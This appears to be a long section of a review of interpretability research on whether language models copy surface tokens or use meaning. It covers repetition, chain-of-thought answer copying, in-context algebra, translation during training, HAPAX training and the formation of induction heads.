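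The models might have given the repeated word a lower probability because a new sentence often introduces something new. To test this, Wang gave four models openings that lead naturally to the repeated word, such as "That word again:". Its average probability still began to fall in all four.

The models also kept attending to the block. On a sample of ten words, as the number of copies rose from three to 30, the share of attention that Qwen2.5-1.5B's last layer directed to the block rose from 11% to 47%, while the word's probability fell by about half. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible reason: the internal state of a much-repeated word comes to resemble that of the token marking the start of a text, which tends to attract attention. Wang did not test whether this causes the decline.

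At much longer distances, the surface route seems to matter more for finding a passage, although a model may still use the passage's meaning once it has found it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) compared questions that share a word with an earlier passage and questions that only describe it. Descriptions worked 95% of the time when the passage was close to the question. With 32,000 or 128,000 tokens of text, they worked at most 16% of the time for distant passages, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. A shared word could still lead the models to such a passage.

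### Replacing the copies with near-synonyms

Repeating a word also repeats its meaning, so the results above cannot show whether the repeated word or the repeated meaning raised the word's probability. The same problem arises in ordinary text. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, found that when models reused the grammatical structure of an earlier sentence, they also tended to repeat more of its words and meaning.

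Wang tried to separate the two by replacing the 30 copies with 30 near-synonyms from a hand-made list, leaving out the word itself. For "river", the block might contain "stream" and "creek". Wang then measured the probability of the original word one clause later, along with the total probability of the related words:

| Model | Original word after 30 copies | Related words after 30 copies | Original word after near-synonyms | Related words after near-synonyms |
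|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 0.260 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.316 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.109 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.164 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.105 |

After exact repetition, the original word was 7 to 36 times as likely as all the related words together. After the near-synonyms, the related words together were 8 to 13 times as likely as the original word. Wang concludes that raising the probability of a semantic field is separate from raising the probability of a particular word.

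But the near-synonyms in the block came from the same list as the related words whose probability Wang measured. A model that has just read "stream" and "creek" can assign those words a higher probability by copying the strings. The surface route could therefore produce both contrasting results.

The small rise in the original word's probability is better evidence of a semantic effect. The probability was between 0.012 and 0.031 after the near-synonyms, but below 0.001 after random nouns, 30 copies of "table" or no block at all. Copying can't explain this increase of more than tenfold, because the original word appeared nowhere in the prompt. A model could still have learned which words tend to occur together without representing what they mean. Filling the block with translations, such as "rivière" and "Fluss" for "river", would be a stricter test.

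The replacement test is weaker evidence about why the probability falls after many copies. Wang attributes the decline to exact repetition rather than the length of the block, but the block of random nouns never contained the original word, so the test can't show what would happen after three copies of that word and 27 other words.

In another of Wang's experiments, the prompt stated the word once as an answer, then added a block before asking for the answer again. When the block contained random nouns or copies of "table", the word's probability did not rise and then fall, which suggests that length alone does not cause that pattern. But extra copies of the word also did much less harm in this setting. Three of the four models had average drops of only 6% to 14%, and OLMo-2-7B's average probability rose from 0.27 at one copy to 0.62 at 30.

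### Repetition priming and instruction tuning

In psychology, "repetition priming" is the effect that a recent encounter with a word has on how a person processes it. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, measured a similar effect in 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions, and eight were instruction-tuned.

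The models had to classify nouns such as "tiger" as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, and the earlier answers stayed in the prompt. Ren and Wang calculated:

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

priming = margin at the fourth appearance − margin at the first

In the base models, priming ranged from 5.0 to 6.9, and the number of words between appearances made no significant difference. Priming of 5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 150. Six of the instruction-tuned models gained less, between 2.1 and 3.8. The other two got worse with repetition, with priming of −1.6 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and −4.1 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In most instruction-tuned models, the effect also became less favourable as the gap between appearances grew.

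The reversal did not appear in a second task, in which the same word completed several different sentences. Instruction-tuned models gained 0.6 to 1.9 in log probability, compared with 2.1 to 4.1 for base models.

Much of the priming in the classification task may come from copying the earlier answer. When "tiger" appears again, the prompt already contains "tiger" followed by "living". When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models' average priming fell to 0.7, about 15% of its previous level. In seven of the eight instruction-tuned models, repetition then made the correct answer less likely relative to the incorrect one.

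Copying the old answer does not explain the whole benefit of having seen a word before, because some benefit remained when that answer was wrong. Ren and Wang taught the models to use the labels A and B, then swapped them. A model that copied the old label should have done worse on words it had already seen. But the base version of Llama-3-8B had a margin of 5.0 on those words and 4.0 on new ones. Three of the seven base models showed a significant benefit, and none of the instruction-tuned models did. The Llama result comes from only 20 words in each group, and it doesn't show whether the benefit came from the word's string or its meaning.

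Ren and Wang also ranked attention heads by how closely their attention to a word's earlier appearances predicted priming. They ablated the top ten heads in two pairs of models:

| Model | Priming, intact | Top 10 heads removed | Random 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 2.05 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
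| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 2.31 | 2.14 | 2.25 |

This is good evidence that the base models depend on attention to earlier appearances. The evidence that instruction-tuned models don't is weaker, because attention and priming were barely correlated in those models (below 0.12) and the ranking may have missed the heads that matter. The experiment also does not show whether the heads copy tokens or meanings.

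Ren and Wang do not identify which part of the later training causes the difference, but suggest that models may learn to avoid repetition in general. The prompt format could also contribute, because only the instruction-tuned models received their prompts as a chat. Wang removed this difference in format by giving both kinds of model the same plain text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a larger average drop than its base version (55% against 46%), but also a higher peak probability (0.209 against 0.134). A general tendency to avoid repetition would not explain the higher peak.

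People in the classification experiment judged repeated words faster, and the benefit faded as more words came between repetitions. The instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern, but repetition never slowed people overall. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, found a related difference in GPT-2. Its predictions matched people's on a new passage but diverged when the passage was repeated. Making some attention heads favour recent tokens brought the model closer to human behaviour.

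### When repeating a word adds information

The number of times a word has appeared does not always determine whether repeating it makes sense. *France or Spain or Germany or France* uses prompts in which repeating a country does make sense. In one, Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. The next sentence lists where she will go and stops after "Germany or". "France" is a natural ending because it is now part of the mathematics option. A control prompt also mentions one country twice, but in a plain list, so repeating it in the next sentence would be redundant.

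People repeated the country 72% of the time in the first kind of prompt and 28% of the time in the control. Most of the 12 models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) showed the same contrast, although those with fewer than 400 million parameters generally did worse. In the control, the smallest model, Pythia-70m, tended to repeat the most recent country, as in "Germany or Germany".

Exact matching could account for much of this contrast. The first sentence contains "Germany or France", so a head that matches "Germany or" would find "France" next, while the control contains no such match. When the researchers changed the order of the countries, the models repeated the right one less often, and the effect was stronger in larger models. People showed no significant effect of order. Llama-2-7b's induction heads are also sensitive to this order, and in the control they did not single out the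 repeated country.

However, activation patching showed that the models distinguish the two mentions by context. In prompts that linked one "France" to physics and the other to maths, the researchers copied the model's activations from each mention into an ambiguous "France". This made the model more likely to continue with the matching subject. The token was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from its context. This experiment did not test whether the same information also leads the model to repeat "France" in the original task.

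### Shared wording inside the model

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's internal representations reflect wording or meaning. They used groups of three texts such as these:

- **Original:** "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- **Paraphrase:** "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- **Distractor:** "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

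At each layer, they reduced every text to one vector, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking the vector at the last token. A group counted as a success if the original and paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor:

success rate = share of groups in which d(original, paraphrase) < both d(original, distractor) and d(paraphrase, distractor)

Shared wording caused failures at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Instruction-tuned models did about as well as base models through the first half of the network and better after that. Even models trained to place texts with similar meanings close together often failed when only an attribute or relation changed, such as from "inside" to "outside".

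A probe could identify the input token easily in the early layers, least well around the middle, and somewhat better again in later layers. Many tests of meaning also gave poor results around the middle, so the layers did not simply replace wording with meaning.

Like the probes discussed earlier, this evidence doesn't establish which route produces an output, because a prediction may use only a small part of what a vector contains. The vectors for the original and the distractor could be close because both sentences contain "motorcycle" and "building", but the model could still use the small difference between "inside" and "outside" to correctly answer a question about where the motorcycle is.

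Rizwan and colleagues changed a model's weights to alter one fact. The model's top prediction then also changed for 57% of unrelated prompts with similar wording and 49% of unrelated prompts with different wording. Wording therefore affects how far an edit spreads. This is their closest evidence about outputs, but it doesn't show how the unedited model makes its predictions.

Counting repeated words is another case where a probe can recover an answer that the model doesn't give. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a list containing "apple" ten times, and the model counted eight. A probe trained on similar lists recovered the right count almost perfectly, even at the layer where the wrong answer became dominant. A feed-forward layer near the end of the network had introduced the "8", and ablating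 that layer changed the answer. The probe may have detected prompt length instead of a count, since longer lists make longer prompts.

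## Reasoning problems: copying an answer or working it out

Language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The answer usually appears in this text before the model gives its final answer, so the model could either work out the final answer from the steps or copy it.

The contrast between copying an answer and working it out is related to the one between the surface and semantic routes, because a model can copy an answer only if the text contains one. The two contrasts are not quite the same, though. A model can copy "72" as a string, or carry over the quantity and write it again, and it can work out an answer using only rules about symbols.

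### Changing the numbers in a worked solution

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, gave three small models school maths problems together with a written solution. A marker at the end of the solution told the model to give its final answer. Liu chose problems that each model could already solve, then changed numbers in the solution by about 30%, or by 1 if they were small. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer:

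| Solution in the prompt | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, correct answer | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Altered steps, correct answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Altered steps, altered answer | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Correct steps, altered answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

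Altering the steps made almost no difference as long as the correct answer was still there. When a wrong answer followed correct steps, Qwen and Llama gave that answer more than 90% of the time, and Gemma did so 57% of the time. Gemma's figures are harder to interpret because it often failed even with an unaltered solution.

Cutting the solution off before the answer raised Qwen's accuracy to 40%. So Qwen can use the information in the steps, but mostly doesn't when there is a number to copy. About three quarters of the shortened solutions were one operation away from the answer. Qwen solved 45% of these correctly and 23% of the others.

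These results concern only the final answer. Liu makes no claim about how models produce the steps, and a model that copies 72 from its own reasoning has still worked out the answer. The format also encourages copying, since "45" naturally follows a solution that ends in 45.

Liu also let the models write their own solutions. Their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning 96–97% of the time overall, and 91–96% of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu treats the matching wrong answers as a sign of copying, but the same pattern would appear if a model made a mistake in its last calculation and reported the result. The altered solutions are therefore better evidence.

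### When the models copy a wrong number

In another test, Liu left the correct solution intact and added a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45." Qwen and Llama gave the added number 87–95% of the time. On the problems where it could handle the format, Gemma did so only 12–19% of the time. Gemma had copied wrong numbers more often when the correct answer was missing, so having both numbers available may have helped it avoid the wrong one.

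The words around the number mattered too:

| Text added after the solution | Qwen copied the number | Llama copied the number |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence giving it as the answer | 89% | 88% |
| "But wait, actually it should be" and the number | 77% | 85% |
| The number alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note:" and the number | 21% | 34% |

A head that always copied the last number would not be so sensitive to wording. The models seem to copy a number when the surrounding words mark it as an answer. They could be matching familiar phrases without processing their meaning, so this is only weak evidence that meaning affects which number they copy.

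Liu's experiments don't show whether the models copy the number as a string or as a quantity. In one control, Liu replaced numbers in the solutions with English words, which lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. The errors were concentrated where the final answer was spelled out. A model that reads "seventy-two" and writes "72" can't be copying the string. Testing only problems with spelled-out answers, while ablating token and concept induction heads separately, would show which kind of copying the models use.

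Copying also became more selective in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B gave the added wrong number about 10% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 5–32% of the time, depending on the number. But both still depended heavily on having the correct answer in the solution, and rarely reached it otherwise. When the steps were already altered, altering the answer as well lowered accuracy by 94 points in Qwen and 80 in Llama.

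### How concentrated the copying heads are

To find the heads responsible, Liu ranked them by how strongly they attended to the correct answer from the end of the solution. Setting the outputs of the top five to zero lowered Llama's accuracy from 99% to 79%, while removing random heads had no effect. Removing Qwen's top five had no effect either. Qwen's accuracy was still 86% without its top 14 heads, but fell to 57% without 17 and to 22% without 20.

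In Gemma, removing the five heads ranked highest by attention lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The head with the largest effect, head 14.4, was not among those five, and removing it alone lowered accuracy by 19.4 points.

Zero ablation therefore suggests that copying depends on a few heads in Llama, one main head in Gemma and many heads in Qwen. Mean ablation gives a different picture:

| Model | Drop with zero ablation | Drop with mean ablation |
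|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 points (top 5 heads) | At most 6.5 points |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.4 points (head 14.4) | 0.5 points (head 14.4), 52 points (top 20) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5 points (top 20) | 33.5 points (top 20) |

Later layers in Gemma probably rely on the constant part of head 14.4's output, which mean ablation preserves. Liu says mean and zero ablation agree on groups of heads, but in Llama the largest drop under mean ablation was only about a third of the drop under zero ablation. This weakens the evidence that a few heads do the copying in Llama.

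The heads also overlap only partly with induction heads. Of the top 20 heads for this task, seven were among the top 20 induction heads in Gemma, five in Llama, and two in Qwen, where the overlap is close to chance.

### Steps that still affect the answer

Altered steps had little effect in Liu's experiments because the prompt also supplied the rest of the solution. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, instead changed a value and let the model continue from there. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to write out each step as it multiplied long numbers or found the best path through a grid of numbers. In one multiplication, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59,471 instead of 59,451. We would expect this result if the model used the altered digit in its calculation.

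Copying still interfered with some of these calculations. When one step multiplied 7967 by 1, the model copied 7967 and ignored a changed carry. Such shortcuts, usually with 0 or 1, were the most common reason that a change failed to affect the result.

Together, the two studies suggest that a model can compute one step at a time while it writes, then copy the result into its final answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B through which written steps affect the final answer. They took heads' outputs from a run with written reasoning and patched them into a run in which the model had to answer directly.

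No single head made much difference, but sets of heads moved the model's predictions toward those it made after reasoning. Some of this effect could come from the heads carrying the answer itself. But outputs from a different problem also had a weaker effect, so the heads probably carry something more general as well.

### Algebra with letters that change meaning

In ordinary maths problems, a model may already know facts about the numbers. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, prevented this by training small models on letters whose meanings changed from one prompt to the next. Their main model has four layers with eight heads each. Each training prompt lists 200 facts such as "kb=i", where the letters stand for elements of a group (a set with a rule for combining any two elements). The model has to infer from these facts what each letter does.

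An invented example uses a clock with four hours. The letters p, q, r and s stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and combining two letters means adding their hours. The answer to "qr=" is therefore s, because 1 + 2 = 3. A model could get such answers in five ways, and Todd and colleagues built a separate set of test prompts for each:

| Method | Earlier facts | Problem | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
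| Copy the exact fact | qr=s | qr= (s) | 100% |
| Copy a reordered fact | rq=s | qr= (s) | 98% |
| Recognise the element that changes nothing | pq=q | pr= (r) | 99% |
| Rule out the other letters | qp=q, qq=r, qs=p | qr= (s) | 97% |
| Chain facts together | ss=r, qs=p, ps=s | qr= (s) | 60% |

Ruling out letters works because combining q with different letters must give different results. The results q, r and p already appear in that row's facts, so only s is left. The researchers removed both the exact fact and its reordered version from the test prompts for the last three methods, so the model could not copy either.

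Exact copying could solve about 68% of ordinary training prompts, averaged over prompt lengths, and copying a reordered fact another 12%. Where neither was possible, recognising the element that changes nothing could solve 29% of prompts, ruling out letters another 39%, and chaining another 17%. The model answered 87% of these prompts correctly, so it had learned more than copying.

These percentages show which methods could solve a problem, not which ones the model used. They also depend on the order the researchers applied the methods in, because each method received credit only for problems that the earlier ones had not solved.

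Activation patching provides more direct evidence. The researchers patched head 3.6 from prompts with an exact match into prompts where copying was impossible. This raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while patching any other head raised it by at most 0.08. Patching head 3.6 from prompts with a reordered fact raised the probability by 0.48.

Head 3.6 copies a fact whether or not it is valid. In some groups, changing the order of two elements can change the result, so copying a reordered fact may give the wrong answer. On prompts from such groups, the letter the head promoted most was the one it attended to most 97% of the time, but it was correct only 32.5% of the time.

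Head 3.6 also helps in problems that copying can't solve. For "pr=", head 3.1 raises the logits of both p and r, and head 3.6 lowers the logit of p, the identity element. Removing head 3.6 would probably damage both copying and this other method, so the total drop in accuracy would not measure how much copying contributes to it.

The researchers could also make the model apply this method to problems whose answer was neither of the two letters being combined. When they added a vector to the output of the last attention layer, the model answered with one of those letters 99% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the element that changes nothing, the model chose the right-hand one 96% of the time.

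This method is closer to the semantic route than copying is, because it depends on a letter's role rather than on which letter it is. But that role exists only within one prompt, and the model learned only this kind of algebra. A language model trained on ordinary text might solve the same problems differently.

### Matching objects or relations

Written reasoning can also help a model solve a problem after researchers have removed the heads it needs to answer directly. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested models that process images and text. They showed a model two pictures labelled with a nonsense word and asked which of two further pictures the word also described. For example, both labelled pictures might show a small object, a large one and another small one. One option would then repeat this size pattern with new objects, while the other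 would reuse the original objects in a different pattern.

To find the heads behind the choice in Gemma-4-26B, the researchers patched between prompts that presented the two options in opposite orders. They then set the outputs of the heads that most favoured the matching pattern to zero:

| Heads removed | Direct answers matching the pattern | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
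| Strongest head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest heads | 50% | 100% |

With two options, random guessing would score 50%, and so would always answering "A", because the researchers tested both orders. The direct answers clearly depended on these heads, but the result doesn't show that the heads represent the pattern. The two prompts used for patching also differed in whether the correct answer was "A" or "B", so the heads might represent the correct letter instead.

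Another experiment supports the original interpretation. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles whose answers are coloured grids, removing the same three heads also hurt the model's performance more than removing random heads did, so the heads seem to do more than choose between two letters. But the results in the table come from only 60 answers per condition and use only zero ablation. They would be more convincing with mean ablation and a random-head control on the picture task.

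Minegishi and colleagues leave open how written reasoning restores the correct answer. The model may describe the pattern in words, write that image A matches it, and then copy "A" into its final answer. The written steps would then supply an answer to copy, which the original problem lacks. Removing the heads that copy the conclusion from the written reasoning would test this.

Written steps don't help every model. With them, GPT-5.4-mini chose the matching pattern 83% of the time, up from 32%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so almost 100% of the time, up from 43%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 89% to 85%.

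### Evidence from much larger models

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of three open models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. On competition maths problems, shuffling the lines of the reasoning barely affected accuracy, so these models did not depend on the answer being in the last line. Inserting false answers three times as often as the true one also had no effect, so the models were not simply copying the most frequent answer.

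However, these models may identify the right answer and then copy it. When Chen and colleagues hid every digit in the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. Hiding the digits removed both the stated answer and the numbers needed to calculate it, so the result doesn't show whether the models copied the answer or worked it out.

Writing before answering also helped these models. With its earlier reasoning removed, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved none of the problems when it had to answer immediately, but 46% when it could write freely first.

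The strongest models may need written steps for fewer problems. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time in Minegishi and colleagues' main task. When the pictures had only the number of objects in common, the models scored between 82.5% and 99%. Newer models may do better, but high scores alone would not show how they choose.

None of these studies intervened inside a frontier model, so we don't know whether the strongest current models have separate heads for copying a stated answer and for working one out, or whether their written reasoning bypasses the heads they use for direct answers. Researchers could still repeat Liu's test without access to the internals, on models that let them supply part of the reasoning. They would compare a correct solution that ends in a wrong answer with the same solution cut off before the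 answer.

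## Training: when each route appears and what strengthens it

Most of the experiments so far used models that had finished training. They can show that a model has two routes, but not which one it learned first or whether learning one requires the other. To find out, researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, or change what the model learns from its training text.

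### Copying first, translation later

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on text in nine languages, half of it English, without deliberately including any translated texts. They saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens and tested each one by showing it five words with their translations and having it translate a sixth.

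The test covered 100 concepts in all 72 combinations of source and target language. In 77% of the word pairs, the two words share no tokens, so copying from the source word can't help. In another 18.5% they share some tokens, and in 4.4% they are identical, as with "ala", which means "wing" in both Spanish and Italian.

| Tokens processed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | Copied a word from the examples in 34% of its answers, the highest rate in training |
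| 7.5 billion | Began to copy the word it should translate more often than words from the examples |
| 9.5 billion | Repeated a word correctly 94% of the time when asked for the same language |
| 11 billion | Gave its first correct translations without shared tokens |
| 37 billion (end) | Translated 32% of the words correctly |

Together, the two kinds of copying peaked at 56% of the model's answers. Shared tokens helped the model learn some translations sooner, but they could also cause errors. When translating the German "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, the model copied "irr" and continued with "irréparable" instead of writing "erroné".

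A translation without shared tokens could still come from a stored pair of strings. Körner and colleagues counted how often each source word and its translation appeared in the training text, both separately and close together. These counts explained only 8.7% of the variation in when the model first translated a pair correctly. We would expect a stronger relationship if the model had memorised words that appeared together. But a first correct answer is a noisy measure of learning, since the model translated 58% of the pairs correctly at at least one checkpoint and only 32% at the end.

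The figure of 11 billion tokens also depends on this model and test. A different set of words could change it, and none of the five examples used a word spelled the same in both languages, which may have discouraged copying. The model's training was also short. EuroLLM 1.7B, a model of similar size trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 61% on the same test.

### The margin between translating and copying

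To see how the two answers competed inside the model, Körner and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer L and calculated a translation-over-copy margin:

m(L) = log p(L, translation) − log p(L, source word)

For words of several tokens, the log probability was divided by the word's length. The change in the margin from one layer to the next shows which answer gained on the other. In an invented example, layer 12 gives "Tanz" a probability of 0.02 and "dance" 0.04, so the margin is −0.69. At layer 13, "Tanz" stays at 0.02 and "dance" rises to 0.08, so the margin falls to −1.39, which means that this step promotes copying.

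In the trained model, the steps from layer 7 to 8 and from layer 12 to 13 promoted copying the most. Both effects appeared early in training and remained until the end. The model's answers changed because translations gained a little in most other layers, especially near the output. The model seems to have learned to translate without losing its copying mechanism.

The researchers then looked for the weights responsible. They used ExPLAIND, a method that estimates how much each group of weights contributes to changes in the loss during training, and doubled or halved the weights it identified:

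| Weights | Doubled | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Value matrices of attention, layers 0–2 | Copying almost tripled in the final model | Exact copies of the source word fell from 2,203 to 964 |
| Selected weights in layers 6–9 | More copying from the examples | More copying from the examples |

Halving the first group weakened copying but lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points, mostly on words that the model could translate by copying. No intervention in the study weakened translation while largely sparing copying, so the study shows only half of a double dissociation.

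Halving the second group of weights increased copying from the examples, and so did doubling them, although ExPLAIND had identified this group as suppressing copying. Körner and colleagues suggest that these weights mainly control where the model copies from. Any large change to them might disrupt this.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the middle layers (10–15) of the final 24-layer model with the same layers from earlier checkpoints, without further training. With layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, the hybrid reached 90% of the final model's accuracy. They conclude that the middle layers had largely developed a shared representation of meaning before the model could make full use of it.

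That conclusion is plausible, but 18 of the hybrid's 24 layers were finished. A second hybrid, with finished layers 0–15 and early top layers, did about as well during the first half of training. Hybrids with finished bottom layers always improved on the original checkpoint, while adding only the finished middle layers did not help. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the bottom layers. The hybrids give better evidence about copying. Only the second hybrid avoided the early surge in copying, which suggests that the bottom and middle layers together help to limit it.

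### Training without a reward for copying

Copying came first in this model, but translation may not depend on it. To test this, researchers need to weaken copying during training and see whether the other abilities still develop.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trains models with a method called HAPAX, named after "hapax legomenon", a word that occurs only once in a text. In ordinary training, the loss on every token affects the model's weights. HAPAX ignores the loss on a token if the same token has already followed the same preceding token in that text. Suppose "waxwing" is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". In "the waxwing saw another waxwing", the second "w" still counts because "w" has not followed "another" before, but the second "ax" and "wing" don't. They stay in the model's input, but its predictions of them don't affect the weights.

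Removing the reward for copying worked better than acting on the induction heads directly, which the researchers had tried first. When they penalised the usual attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position further along, so a low prefix-matching score doesn't prove that a model has stopped copying. When they repeatedly reset the weights of induction heads in a smaller model, it developed three times as many.

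An ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with one billion parameters, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but HAPAX training omitted the loss on 31.7% of them. After training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. At some point in training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

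The number of ignored tokens alone does not explain the drop in copying. The researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 training steps, it repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

They then tested 34 few-shot tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into English. Since some tasks have only a few possible answers, the right one can appear in the examples by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second version of each test that excluded examples with the right answer:

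| Model | Loss ignored | Accuracy, standard examples | Accuracy, answer excluded | Better than the ordinary model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% | 15.1% | |
| HAPAX | 31.7% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 26 of 28 tasks |
| Stricter HAPAX | 52.5% | 10.9% | 12.8% | 16 of 26 tasks |

The last column counts only tasks with a statistically significant difference. The stricter version also omits the loss when the earlier tokens were merely similar, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 89% lower than the ordinary model's. It still outperformed the ordinary model on most tasks when the examples excluded the answer, but its average accuracy was lower. The researchers expected some harm because this rule also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying.

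### Does the semantic route depend on copying?

HAPAX is good evidence that the semantic route can develop without strong copying developing first. The HAPAX model formed concept induction heads with scores similar to those in the ordinary model. Removing its function vector heads reduced its few-shot accuracy, as it does in ordinary models. When the examples excluded the answer, both models began to solve the tasks at about the same point in training.

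However, the 26 wins overstate the benefit, because HAPAX removes a reward for copying but also adds a reward for avoiding it. It counts the loss only where the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the text. The model can therefore improve its predictions by finding the tokens that did follow the current token and ruling them out. This requires the same matching as induction, but makes the matched tokens less likely instead of more likely. Consistent with this, six of the HAPAX model's ten best-matching heads lowered the logit of the correct token on repeated random tokens, compared with two of the ordinary model's ten.

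A tendency to rule out earlier answers helps when none of the examples has the right answer. In a sentiment task with two labels, this means every example has the label that is wrong for the test sentence. The HAPAX model's score rose from 17.4% with standard examples to 36.8% in this version, while the ordinary model's fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the models understood the sentences.

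Tasks whose answers rarely repeat are better evidence, because excluding the answer makes little difference to them. On translation, the ordinary model scored 4.3%, the HAPAX model 6.1% and the stricter model 7.9%. On tasks such as plurals and antonyms, the HAPAX model scored 39.8% and the ordinary model 30.3%.

Performance did drop on tasks that combine the routes. When the model had to pick the fruit or the animal from a list of three words, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 17.7%. The HAPAX model may have identified the right word but failed to repeat it, so a drop on such a task doesn't show that a model has lost the word's meaning.

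Models this small translate too poorly to show whether a good translator could manage without copying. Larger models may also have abilities that rely on copying, such as long written reasoning. A second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave similar results. HAPAX was ahead on all 29 tasks that showed a significant difference when the examples excluded the answer. But these models are still small, and the problem of ruling out earlier answers remains.

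HAPAX also weakened copying without eliminating it, so the experiment can't show that the semantic route would develop with no copying at all. It doesn't test whether copying depends on the semantic route either, but the induction circuit that Fittschen and colleagues wrote by hand suggests that copying can work without one.

### What in the training text produces induction heads

If removing the reward for predictable repetitions weakens induction heads, the amount of repetition in the training text should affect how they form. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models to measure this. They found that two training settings predict when induction heads appear:

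number of updates = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

In the formula, B is the number of texts in each update (one adjustment of the model's weights), C is the length of each text in tokens, and T is about 574,000. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads will appear after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Its predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed numbers of tokens in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

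Longer texts also produced stronger induction heads. No induction heads formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer. A longer text contains more repeated pairs of tokens, so Aoyama and colleagues varied the amount of repetition while keeping the length fixed. More repetition made the heads stronger but did not make them appear significantly earlier. When only 30% of the texts contained a repeated pair, induction heads did not form.

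In further experiments with artificial data, whether induction heads formed depended mainly on how often pairs of tokens repeated and how reliably the first token predicted the second. High values of both were enough, even though the tokens had no meaning. This supports the view that models learn exact copying from patterns in the order of tokens.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimated which training samples most influenced induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The top samples included repetitive text such as XML, computer code, LaTeX documents, and meaningless strings that repeated "Aczg". Retraining the models while ignoring the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, made the heads form more slowly. Repeating those samples made the heads form faster, while ignoring or repeating random samples had little effect.

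The heads eventually reached similar strength in every case. They also began to form when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. Repetitive documents therefore speed up the heads' formation, but ordinary text also contains enough repetition to produce them.

The same work reports that strengthening induction heads improved in-context learning and weakening them harmed it, which seems to conflict with HAPAX. The disagreement may depend on what counts as in-context learning, because a measure that improves with copying will rise and fall with the strength of induction heads. In the HAPAX model, the token-loss difference got worse during training, while few-shot performance held up. When the researchers calculated that difference only at positions that copying can't predict, the HAPAX model did at least as well as the ordinary one.

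### When copying develops before suppression

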